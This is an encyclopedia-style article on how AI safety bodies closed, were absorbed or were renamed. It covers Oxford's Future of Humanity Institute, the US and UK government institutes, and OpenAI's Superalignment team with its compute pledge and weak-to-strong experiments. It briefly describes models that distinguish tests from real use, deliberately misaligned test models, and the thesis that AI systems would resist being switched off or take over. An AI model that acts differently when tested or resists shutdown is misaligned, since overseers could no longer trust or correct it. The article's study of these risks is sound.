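# Closure, reorganization and repurposing of AI safety institutions

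## What counts as an AI safety institution, and how one can end

An AI safety institution is an organization, government body or named team whose main purpose is to study or reduce serious risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). An early one, the Future of Humanity Institute, opened at Oxford University in 2005. AI companies later set up their own safety teams, donors funded independent research groups, and in November 2023 the British and American governments announced national AI safety institutes. Several of the best-known bodies have since closed, merged into their parent organizations, or continued under a new name and mission.

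*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. People may misuse it, for instance to mount cyberattacks or build biological weapons. Systems may malfunction, which includes both ordinary unreliability and loss of human control. Wide use may harm society as a whole, for example through the labour market or by eroding people's autonomy.

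Work on these risks takes several forms. Alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Other researchers test frontier models, the most capable models of their time, for dangerous abilities. Testing by an outside body before the developer releases the model is called pre-deployment testing. Governance researchers study which rules, agreements and public bodies could keep AI development safe.

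People have founded organizations for AI safety work, rather than leaving it to individual academics and engineers, partly because of what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts too early may lock in useless measures, while one that waits may leave people exposed. A permanent staff can collect evidence before anyone has to decide. Testing also now requires specialists, because models more often distinguish tests from real use, Bengio and colleagues report, and inexperienced testers, perhaps even experienced ones, can miss a dangerous ability. The founders of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had a different motive. They wanted to shield researchers from ordinary academic pressures so that they could work on very large questions.

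The definition requires AI safety to be an institution's main purpose. This excludes OpenAI, which builds and sells AI models, but includes the company's Superalignment team, formed in 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. The Future of Humanity Institute is harder to classify, because its members helped start fields including AI alignment and AI governance but also wrote about human enhancement and the search for extraterrestrial life. Corporate ethics teams are also borderline, since they mostly study bias and fairness. The International AI Safety Report dropped bias and privacy from the scope of its 2026 edition, while some critics fault the government institutes for neglecting such concerns. The distinction between ethics and safety teams matters less when considering how institutions end, because a company's executives can close either kind of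 team by the same means.

### Four kinds of home

An institution's host is the larger body (a university, company or government department) that employs its staff and can close it. Its patron is the person or political leadership whose support keeps it funded and protected. Sometimes one person fills both roles, as when a chief executive champions a team inside the company. Often the roles are separate, and the institution can lose either one while keeping the other.

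At a university, a faculty or department employs the researchers, often on fixed-term contracts, and much of the money may come from outside grants and gifts. The Faculty of Philosophy hosted the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded for an initial period of three years. Outside money gives such an institute limited protection, because a donor cannot hire anyone without the host's consent. A faculty can also end an institute without abolishing it, by letting the researchers' contracts run out.

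A company pays its safety team from the same funds as its product teams, and its executives can dissolve the team at short notice. The team has no board and no legal existence apart from the company. But it has daily access to unreleased models and the computing power needed to study them, which outsiders have to negotiate for.

Government institutes employ public servants, spend public money and answer to a minister or department head. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that the early British, American and Japanese institutes all had a technical staff, a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. Their central work was testing models, but they also did research, worked on standards and connected governments, industry and society. An institute without regulatory powers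 needs developers' consent to access unreleased models, unless some other body can compel developers to provide it. Companies will judge how much cooperation is worthwhile from the attitude of the institute's political patron, so the patron matters to them as well as to the staff.

The American institute, now under its third name, shows that an institute's host and its patron can be different bodies. It belongs to the Commerce Department, but officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

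An independent nonprofit employs its own staff, and its own board decides whether to close it. It has no host, but it has patrons, usually a few foundations or wealthy donors, and a donor with no formal power over it can still force it to close by ending its funding. One such patron was the FTX Future Fund, which in 2022 gave away money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A nonprofit can also host other organizations. METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, started as a team inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center.

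Some AI safety work is shared between institutions. The International AI Safety Report, for example, has an independent writing team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a secretariat with staff from the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Either institute could withdraw its own staff from the secretariat, but not the other's.

### Closure, absorption, repurposing and spin-out

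An institution closes when it stops existing as an organization and has no legal or administrative successor. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in this sense on 16 April 2024. Its former staff still do research at Oxford and elsewhere, but they do not form a successor organization.

In an absorption, the host dissolves a team and distributes its people and tasks among other teams, as OpenAI did with Superalignment in 2024. This can look just like closure from outside, but the host keeps at least some of the staff and says the work continues, a claim one can check.

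Repurposing keeps the organization and changes its mission, name or reporting line. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (Carvao, 2025).

A spin-out moves a team from its host into a separate legal entity, after which the host can no longer close the team. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which The Decoder lists among the Future of Humanity Institute's spin-offs, separated three years before the institute closed and so survived the closure.

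Repurposing is the loosest of these terms because a new name is enough to qualify. Observers of the American case immediately disagreed about how much the new name meant. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted its president, Brad Carson, who saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. A month later, Carvao (2025), discussing the same announcement, argued that dropping "safety" marked a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, toward speed and global competitiveness. Deciding between these views would require comparing the institute's written mandate, staff and actual work before and after the change. Until someone does that, calling the institute "repurposed" means only that it changed.

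Dates need similar care, because measuring an institution's lifespan by its official closing date can overstate how long it was in working order. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the Future of Humanity Institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The public learned of the closure in April 2024, when a landing page with a four-paragraph statement replaced the institute's website, as Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

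### What can outlast an institution

Carry-over is whatever passes from an institution to a successor or to other organizations. Seven things can carry over: people, ideas, tools and data, agreements and access, budget, legal authority, and the name. Each needs its own test because they can go to different places. For example, a successor can inherit the name and budget while the researchers and their methods go elsewhere.

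An institution's people persist if they still work on the same problem, and a job somewhere in the AI industry is not enough. Carina Prunkl, whose 2021 paper on research ethics is among the key papers of the Future of Humanity Institute, was a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report 2026. Allan Dafoe, Miles Brundage and Anders Sandberg, whose work is on the same list, reviewed the report informally. This is decent evidence that all four persist, but it is weaker for the three reviewers because reviewing a draft may take only an afternoon. It is not evidence about the rest of the staff. Calculating the share of staff who persist would require a full staff list from the closing date and a later occupation for everyone on it, including those who left the field.

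An idea persists if others use it and trace it to its source. The tracing is harder to establish. Brundage and colleagues published a report on the "malicious use" of AI in 2018, which the Future of Humanity Institute counts among its key papers, and Bengio and colleagues use the same two words for one of their three groups of risk. This suggests influence, but the phrase is ordinary English and the two groups could easily have arrived at it separately. A citation would be better evidence, as would testimony from someone who took the idea from the earlier work. An institution's own account of its influence is weaker evidence, and Sandberg (2024) warns in the preamble to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that his history of the institute will be neither unbiased nor complete.

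The criterion for tools and data is whether people use them after the change. Software has persisted in the sense that matters for safety if another team maintains it, runs it on new models and publishes the results. If it sits untouched in a public archive, it has survived only as a document. An institution's continued activity is only weak evidence that its earlier tools are still in use. NIST, the standards agency that houses the American center, reports that the center evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The center was therefore still testing models ten months after "safety" was dropped from its name, but only a description of the methods could establish whether the staff used the old institute's tests. A lack of new publications does not show that testing has ended, because a body can keep testing without publishing.

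Agreements persist if the successor is a party to them and the other side still keeps to them. If a developer had promised an institute early access to its models, evidence of persistence would be either a text that names the successor or a renewal, plus at least one dated test of a model before its release. New agreements do not show that earlier ones persist. Under the name CAISI, the American center signed a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined and a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency. These show that the center could still find partners, but not whether AI developers kept the promises they had made to its predecessor.

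Funding is easier to measure, but the comparison should be between the amounts available for the same work in successive years, whoever now controls the money. The American center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. That shows their relative size, but judging whether an institution has persisted requires comparing its funding over time. Even then, its budget can stay the same while the money goes to different work.

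Legal authority persists if a law in force names the body or gives its functions to a successor. The early institutes had no regulatory powers, so they had little authority to pass on. A statute could at least protect a body's existence. The House Science Committee (2026) published bill text in June 2026 that would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days from enactment to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST. If the bill became law, a later secretary could deprive the center of resources but could not lawfully abolish it without a further act of Congress.

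An institution's name is the easiest thing to check, but it is the least reliable guide to the rest of the institution. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Donald Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order told all executive departments and agencies to use "superintelligence" instead. Within two weeks, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was calling the American center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order probably explains the new name, in which case we can learn almost nothing about the center from the renaming. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page has the new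 title above a news item that still uses the old one. The British institute, by contrast, kept its initials, AISI, when it changed "Safety" to "Security" in 2025.

### The main cases by date

For government bodies the founding date is that of the public announcement. For spin-outs the host is the organization that the team left.

| Institution | Host | Founded | Date of change | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
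| Future of Humanity Institute | Faculty of Philosophy, University of Oxford | 2005 | 16 April 2024 | Closure |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Future of Humanity Institute, University of Oxford | 2018 | 2021 | Spin-out |
| FTX Future Fund | FTX Foundation | 2022 | 2022 | Closure |
| METR | Alignment Research Center | 2022 | 2023 | Spin-out |
| Superalignment team | OpenAI | 2023 | 2024 | Absorption |
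| UK AI Safety Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | November 2023 | February 2025 | Repurposing (AI Security Institute) |
| US AI Safety Institute | NIST, Department of Commerce | November 2023 | 3 June 2025 | Repurposing (CAISI) |
| CAISI | NIST, Department of Commerce | June 2025 | Autumn 2026 | Repurposing (CAISSI) |

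## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005–2024

### From a three-year grant to 40 staff

In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest donation in its history. A small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute. Nick Bostrom, then a young philosopher in the Faculty of Philosophy, had asked the university's development office for money to study the far future and existential risks, meaning events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. According to institute legend, he won Martin over at a donors' dinner. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, found only second-hand accounts of this, since Martin died in 2013 and Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner was which.

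The grant covered a few people for three years. Bostrom hired three researchers, including Anders Sandberg, who later wrote the institute's final report, and freed them from teaching. They could not yet choose their subjects freely. The European Union funded their first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement, and Sandberg recalls that the institute sometimes took on less relevant research to cover its costs. Even so, in 2008 it held a conference on global catastrophic risks, and Bostrom co-edited a book on them.

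AI became a main subject of the institute's work almost by accident. Bostrom began a book about existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). Meanwhile, the institute hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey. In 2017 Allan Dafoe joined to start a programme on AI governance, which became the institute's largest team.

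The money came from a changing set of patrons. Sandberg gives these figures for the main grants:

| Funder | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, initial grant and extensions | £1.3 million | 2006–2012 |
| Oxford Martin School, technology programme | £1.2 million | 2012–2014 |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million | 2013–2016 |
| Private individuals | £760,000 | before 2016 |
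| Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit | $1.8 million | 2015 |
| European Research Council | €2 million | after 2014 |
| Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million | 2017 |
| Open Philanthropy | up to £13.3 million | 2018 |

The Martin School, Amlin and private donors gave a little over £4 million between 2005 and 2016. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, awarded about three times as much, the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. According to Oxford University's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute*, the foundation committed £6 million up front and made the rest contingent on hiring. The institute therefore had to add staff to collect more than half of the money, and it could hire only through the faculty.

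The institute's Research Scholars Programme, led by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, gave young researchers two years to explore. The institute also funded doctoral students from across the university. Just before the COVID-19 pandemic, it had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors.

### The freeze and what followed

One staff member told Ough that in 2019 some of the staff listed threats to the institute in a shared document, and that many of the entries were some version of "administrative headwinds", including a hiring freeze. Routine business was already slow. Sandberg describes a joke unit of measurement, "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Several former staff told Ough that relations got worse when Chris Timpson became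 chair of the faculty in 2018.

The freeze on fundraising and hiring began in 2020, late in the year by Ough's account. Negotiations occasionally lifted it, but never for long. Most of the institute's staff were on two- or three-year contracts, so without regular hiring it would shrink even if the faculty dismissed nobody.

In 2021 the governance team left the university to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. That August Cotton-Barratt resigned too. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said he delegated poorly and put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with Oxford. Cotton-Barratt had shared the letter with colleagues and allies, and someone passed it to the faculty. Bostrom thought this set the institute back administratively by about a year. At the institute's request, Open Philanthropy had also bypassed the faculty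 and asked the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the university took this poorly.

By June 2022, headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations posts, left that month. She had sometimes worked 22-hour days, and the faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator. The institute also lost the ability to update its own website that year.

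Senior staff considered several solutions: joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, leaving the university, or hiring a chief executive to manage the institute while Bostrom directed its research. None of these plans worked. Staff were reluctant to give up the Oxford name, and they suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the move to Physics, although Ough offers no proof.

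In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. In March 2024 Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned that the institute was closing when a university IT worker interrupted him at his desk and told him he would have to return his computer. The institute closed on 16 April. Bostrom told Ough that the news was a relief and that he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020.

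### Why it closed

Oxford has said very little about its reasons. In a statement that Ough prints in full, the university said that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided, after doing so, to close the institute. Bostrom reports that officials told him privately that the university lacked the operational bandwidth to manage the institute.

Sandberg blames Oxford for the institute's "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but he also lists serious failures by the institute itself. He writes that it did not invest enough in university politics to form a stable relationship with its faculty, and that it made several serious missteps because it misjudged how other parts of the university would take a message. It also kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, was blunter, writing that the institute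 "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Many of the offences were petty. Staff used Gmail when they should have used Outlook, travelled without risk assessments, and once forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card, so the faculty kept paying for it.

The institute and the faculty also disagreed about what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, the institute's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Generous grants made this worse because they reduced the institute's need to produce work the faculty respected.

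Oxford and Sandberg both describe an institute too big for the faculty office that administered it. Sandberg says the faculty's limited administrative capacity for hiring, together with the later freeze, left a large part of the 2018 grant unspent. The two accounts differ on whether the faculty could have expanded that office, and whether it wanted to.

Coverage of the closure also drew attention to the institute's associations and to a scandal over an old email by Bostrom. The institute had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has put much of its money into reducing existential risk. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, noted the institute's connection with longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a moral priority, and a £1 million donation from Elon Musk in 2015. Bostrom had sent the email to a transhumanist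 mailing list in 1996, when he was 23, as part of a discussion of offensive ways of speaking. In it he asserted that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist turned critic, found the email, and in January 2023 Bostrom published it with an apology. Torres and others treated the email and the apology as evidence that eugenic ideas lay behind longtermism. The university suspended Bostrom, banned him from contacting his colleagues and investigated him.

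The freeze came more than two years before the email became public, so the email cannot explain it. The fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and patron of effective altruism, cannot explain it either. His businesses collapsed in autumn 2022, after the governance team and Cotton-Barratt had left and the institute had shrunk to its size of five years earlier.

Either scandal could still have influenced the last step, because the faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts, less than a year after the email appeared. But the investigation ended in August 2023 with a finding that Bostrom was not a racist and that his apology was sincere, and he returned to work. The university also told him later, when he asked, that the email had nothing to do with the closure, though this is weak evidence because a university would have reasons to say so whether or not it was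 true. The scandals probably made the institute harder to defend when it was already failing.

Dislike of effective altruism is harder to rule out as a cause of the closure by dates alone, because Open Philanthropy, which belongs to that movement, had funded the institute since 2017. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Ough that the university had "a weird beef" with the movement. But the Global Priorities Institute, which had similar ties and a more conventional academic style, outlasted Bostrom's institute in the same faculty, so such ties were not enough on their own to close an institute.

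Rapid growth under a reluctant host is the explanation that best fits the dates. The freeze came about two years after the record grant, when the institute was at or near its largest. The evidence is incomplete, though, because almost all the detailed testimony comes from the institute's side. Timpson declined to comment to Ough, and the university answered his detailed questions by repeating its short statement. It is also unclear who imposed the freeze, which Sandberg attributes to the faculty and Ough to the university. At the pub gathering that staff called the institute's wake, Toby Ord, a philosopher who had joined in the early years, said its death had been "overdetermined".

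### Lessons in the final report

Sandberg's first advice to anyone who wants to start a similar institute is to seek long-term funding with few restrictions on topic. He argues that this is worth more than a larger sum because researchers need time to work on subjects before they become respectable. The institute's own finances are consistent with this, since its largest grant helped it least for the amount given because much of the money remained unspent.

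Sandberg also advises founders to keep good relations with the host, to find "friendly local translators" who understand both cultures, and to add internal structure gradually as staff numbers grow. This advice conflicts somewhat with his view that the institute succeeded partly because it had a protective bubble around eccentric researchers, held very few planning meetings, and put little weight on hierarchy or credentials. He acknowledges the tension and concedes that minimal structure sometimes backfired. Shielding researchers from the university's demands also keeps them from getting to know the people who decide on the institute's future.

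Short contracts similarly both helped and hurt the institute. Because Oxford could hardly ever fire anyone, the institute offered terms of two or three years so it could take chances on unusual candidates, and it offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them. Sandberg recommends the practice, but it also gave the faculty an easy way to close the institute.

Sandberg quotes one member who doubts that anyone could copy the institute from a list of its practices. This person argues that the "secret sauce" was a small number of rare people and their intellectual culture, and that an administrator who reproduced only the organizational form would get nothing. If that is right, the most important question about the closure is what happened to those people.

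### Where the staff went

Most of the senior researchers whose later careers Ough follows stayed in the field. Armstrong co-founded a start-up that is trying to build fundamentally safe AI and became its chief mathematician. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, was still working on AI governance and strategy in 2025. Ord and his former research assistant, Fin Moorhouse, joined Forethought, an Oxford nonprofit, independent of the university, that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Sandberg went to the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm.

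By late 2026, three of the institute's best-known researchers were working together again on a small scale. Oxford University's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence*, the page of a programme connected with its physics department, lists Sandberg as research lead and Ord and Bostrom as senior affiliates. Ord's main post there is at the Oxford Martin School, which also came out of Martin's gift. According to the biographical page *Media resources and contact information*, Bostrom has founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative and is its director of research.

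Some of the institute's most influential alumni had left long before it closed. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano each spent time there and later helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it further. Leike went on to lead alignment work at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic, a rival AI company. Ough reports that dozens of alumni work at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. These careers are evidence of what the institute did while it was open, but they are little evidence of how well its staff fared after it closed.

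The later careers of the junior researchers who had to leave during the freeze are the hardest to judge. Sandberg says they "have gone on to great things" and that their departures helped create a network of new nonprofits. He may well be right, but he does not list their names and posts.

### Three ideas in later use

Bostrom published his first paper on existential risk in 2002, three years before the institute opened, and the institute turned the concept into a field with conferences, methods and jobs. Some of its researchers studied how much danger comes from nature. If asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards often wiped out species such as ours, humanity's long survival would be very unlikely. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall used this reasoning, with fossil evidence, to put an upper bound on the natural extinction rate, and concluded that humanity's own activities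 probably pose the greater risk. The reasoning has a known weakness, which other institute researchers had named the "anthropic shadow". Nobody survives to observe a catastrophe that kills everyone, so such catastrophes look rarer in the survivors' record than they are. Researchers have to correct for this before they take reassurance from humanity's long survival.

Others took up the field. Ó hÉigeartaigh, while still the institute's administrator, helped set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and became its founding executive director. Ord's book *The Precipice* brought the subject to a wide audience in 2020, and Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord in a speech to the UN General Assembly the following year. The phrase "existential risk" is now in common use, where its source is harder to trace than in these two cases. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026),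 in *Expert Comment*, describe AI companies that warn of existential risks from their own technology, and argue that the public should demand more from these companies than promises of growth.

*Superintelligence* relies on two claims that the institute's researchers had set out in earlier papers. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a very capable system might pursue almost anything, however pointless or harmful. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different goals would have reasons to take some of the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and preventing anyone from switching them off. If both are true, making a system more intelligent will not make it benevolent, and a system with a harmless-sounding goal can still become dangerous.

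Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the book was the best thing he had seen on AI risk. Musk and Bill Gates also praised it, and Musk became a donor to the institute. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on the dangers of future technologies.

It is unclear whether this influence reduced risk. Ough raises the possibility that executives such as Altman would have been less aware of the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Some researchers also doubted the book's picture of the future. Drexler, who worked at the institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a collection of specialized AI services could deliver most of the benefits without a single system that pursues its own goals. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute told Ough that AI seemed to be developing into many systems, so the image of one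 machine that breaks out and takes over the world looked outdated. He added that the technology might yet develop in a way that made the older forecast correct. The two theses do not depend on which forecast is right, because they concern any system that pursues goals, whether there is one or thousands.

The third idea, the unilateralist's curse, came from a 2016 paper by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg. It applies when any one member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. Suppose that publishing a dangerous scientific result would do more harm than good, and that each of ten laboratories able to publish it has an independent 5% chance of concluding the opposite. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, even though all ten mean well and each is usually right. The paper's remedy is for each laboratory to give weight to the others' judgment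 and hold back when most of them would, or better, for them to set up an institution to coordinate the decision.

A dangerous result like this is what Bostrom called an information hazard, meaning true information that can cause harm. The institute's biosecurity researchers applied the concept to biotechnology in 2019, and Sandberg says that staff helped other organizations write policies on such information. He does not name the organizations, so there is much less evidence that others adopted this idea than there is for the other two. Many of the institute's technical reports are still online in its *Archived Papers*.

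The influence of two practical products is easier to trace. Katja Grace's 2017 survey, which asked AI researchers when machines would match human abilities, led to further surveys in 2022 and 2023. Owain Evans and two research scholars developed a benchmark that tests whether a model answers truthfully. According to Ough, major AI developers were still using it in 2025.

### What went missing, and what has replaced it

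The institute's usual method was to pick a neglected topic, show that progress on it was possible, attract able people to it and then let them take it elsewhere. In its last years, work still at an early stage was interrupted. A programme on digital minds, which asked whether AI systems might have experiences and moral claims, had only recently begun. Jan Kulveit had led a successful forecasting project in the first wave of COVID-19 and wanted to expand it worldwide. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but Kulveit needed outside software engineers, and the university's procedures made the grant too difficult to accept, so the project never expanded.

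Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that much of the institute's work was poor and perhaps even harmful. Her main objection is that the institute tended to study AI, pandemics and climate change as separate dangers, whereas she thinks researchers should study the institutions and incentives that produce all of them. Factory farming, for example, makes new animal diseases more likely to reach people, so a researcher who studies only protective equipment misses part of the cause. The institute usually replied that work on such underlying causes is valid but unlikely to bring quick results, especially from a small group. Cremer also thought Bostrom's stubbornness suited a philosopher but not the head of an institute that had to survive politically.

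Four months after the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty of Philosophy and promised "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. Ough assumes that the university meant it as a replacement, but it had entirely new staff and drew much more on classical philosophy than the old institute had. Others proposed an "FHI of the West" in Berkeley, California. The organizations that former staff joined each do part of the old institute's work. Forethought concentrates on the transition to advanced AI, while the Mimir Center seems to let Sandberg work on as wide a range of subjects as he did at Oxford.

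The physics programme comes closest to the institute's breadth. Between February and October 2026 it held 14 discussions on subjects including the economics of AI, data centres in orbit, election security, biological design and self-improving AI. It also belongs to the department that the institute's senior staff once hoped to join. But it consists of small meetings and briefings for decision makers. Its page lists a director, a research lead, advisers and affiliates, but no posts for young researchers, who made up much of the institute at its peak and left because of the freeze.

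## OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023–2024

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, the central problem of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, chief scientist and board member of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problem. They thought superintelligence might arrive within the decade and admitted that OpenAI did not know how to steer or control it.

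### A plan to automate alignment research

To align a superintelligence, Sutskever and Leike wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person. They would then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work and align more capable systems step by step. Training AI systems to do alignment research was already one of the three aims of Leike's previous alignment team, and most of that team joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

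The plan had three stages for aligning the first automated researcher. The team would develop a training method for tasks that people find hard to judge, partly by using AI systems to help judge them. It would then run automated searches of the resulting model for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in its internal workings. Lastly, it would deliberately train some models to be misaligned and test whether its techniques detected them.

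The plan looks circular, because nobody can safely hand alignment research to a system that is not yet aligned. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, praised the resources and the focus but could not see how the plan made the hard parts easier. Leike answered at the time that people only need to align the next generation of models, which is much easier than aligning something vastly smarter than themselves. Whether this works depends on how well each generation can check the next. If small errors add up across generations, later models could be misaligned even if the first was aligned well.

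OpenAI also set a demanding standard for success in a footnote to the announcement. Solving the problem would include convincing other machine learning and safety researchers, with evidence and arguments, that it was solved. The team existed for about ten months of its planned four years, so nobody can say whether it would have met that standard.

### What the computing pledge bound OpenAI to

OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is processing power, mostly from the specialized chips used to train and run AI models. The promise was based only on what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it was smaller than the fifth of the company's computing power that the South China Morning Post reported. If OpenAI's capacity had grown tenfold by 2027, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been 2% of the total.

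The wording also left the timing unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team's work, who said nobody explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% in each of the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

The announcement was also unclear about who would receive the compute. Its opening summary mentioned the new team and the 20% in one sentence, so most people took the compute to be the team's. Further down, OpenAI dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said it expected many teams to contribute. The commitment was only a statement on a company website, which named nobody to measure compute use and set no penalty for falling short.

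By most accounts the team received far less than the headline amount. Six people told Kahn that the team got its compute from the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and that executives routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, relays a similar account from a member of the team, who may be one of the six. In April 2026 Tech Brew summarized a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share of compute at about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

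That figure is embarrassing for OpenAI, but it matches the loosest schedule that Kahn's source described, which left almost all of the compute to the fourth year. Under that schedule, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise in May 2024, but it dissolved the team three years before most of the compute was due.

In a letter from the summer of 2024, published by Senator Brian Schatz's office, five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what share of its compute it was giving to safety research. According to NDTV, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep the promise over multiple years. He added that OpenAI had always meant the 20% for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. The sentence about many teams partly supports him. But the pledge was for superintelligence alignment, and the 2023 announcement described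 the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate, existing work. If any safety research counts toward the 20%, the company could meet its target without devoting any more compute to superintelligence alignment.

### Training a strong model with a weak one

The team's best-known experiment concerned the first stage of the plan. Reinforcement learning from human feedback works when people can tell good answers from bad ones, which they could not do for, say, a million lines of complicated code written by a superhuman programmer. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues had no superhuman model to study, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

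They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label a fresh set of examples, which it did with plenty of mistakes. They then trained the large model, the "student", on those flawed labels. For comparison, they trained the same large model on the correct answers, which gave them a ceiling for what it could do. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

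Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right and the ceiling is 90%. A student that gets 75% right has recovered 15 of the 30 missing points, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers scores 1.

Training rewards the student for copying its teacher, including the teacher's errors, so it is not obvious why the student should ever do better. Burns and colleagues reasoned that a large model has already learned a great deal from its initial training on text, so the teacher only needs to indicate which task to do, not how to do it. The student might then learn what the labels were meant to express and ignore many of the mistakes.

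They tested this with models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute varied by a factor of about ten million. The tasks were 22 sets of language questions, chess puzzles, and reward modelling, which means predicting which of several chatbot answers people will prefer.

| Task | PGR with plain training | PGR with the best simple method |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | About 50% when a model at the level of GPT-2 (2019) supervised GPT-4 | Nearly 80% |
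| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some pairs closer in size | Higher, especially for the largest students |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | 10–20 points higher |

Each task needed a different remedy. For the language questions, the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. The student then copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, but the added term helped little or made results worse when the two models were close in size. For chess, the researchers used a chain of models, each labelling examples for a slightly larger one. The chain barely helped with language and did not help with reward modelling. For reward modelling, they improved results by first training the student on the text of the chatbot conversations without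 ratings.

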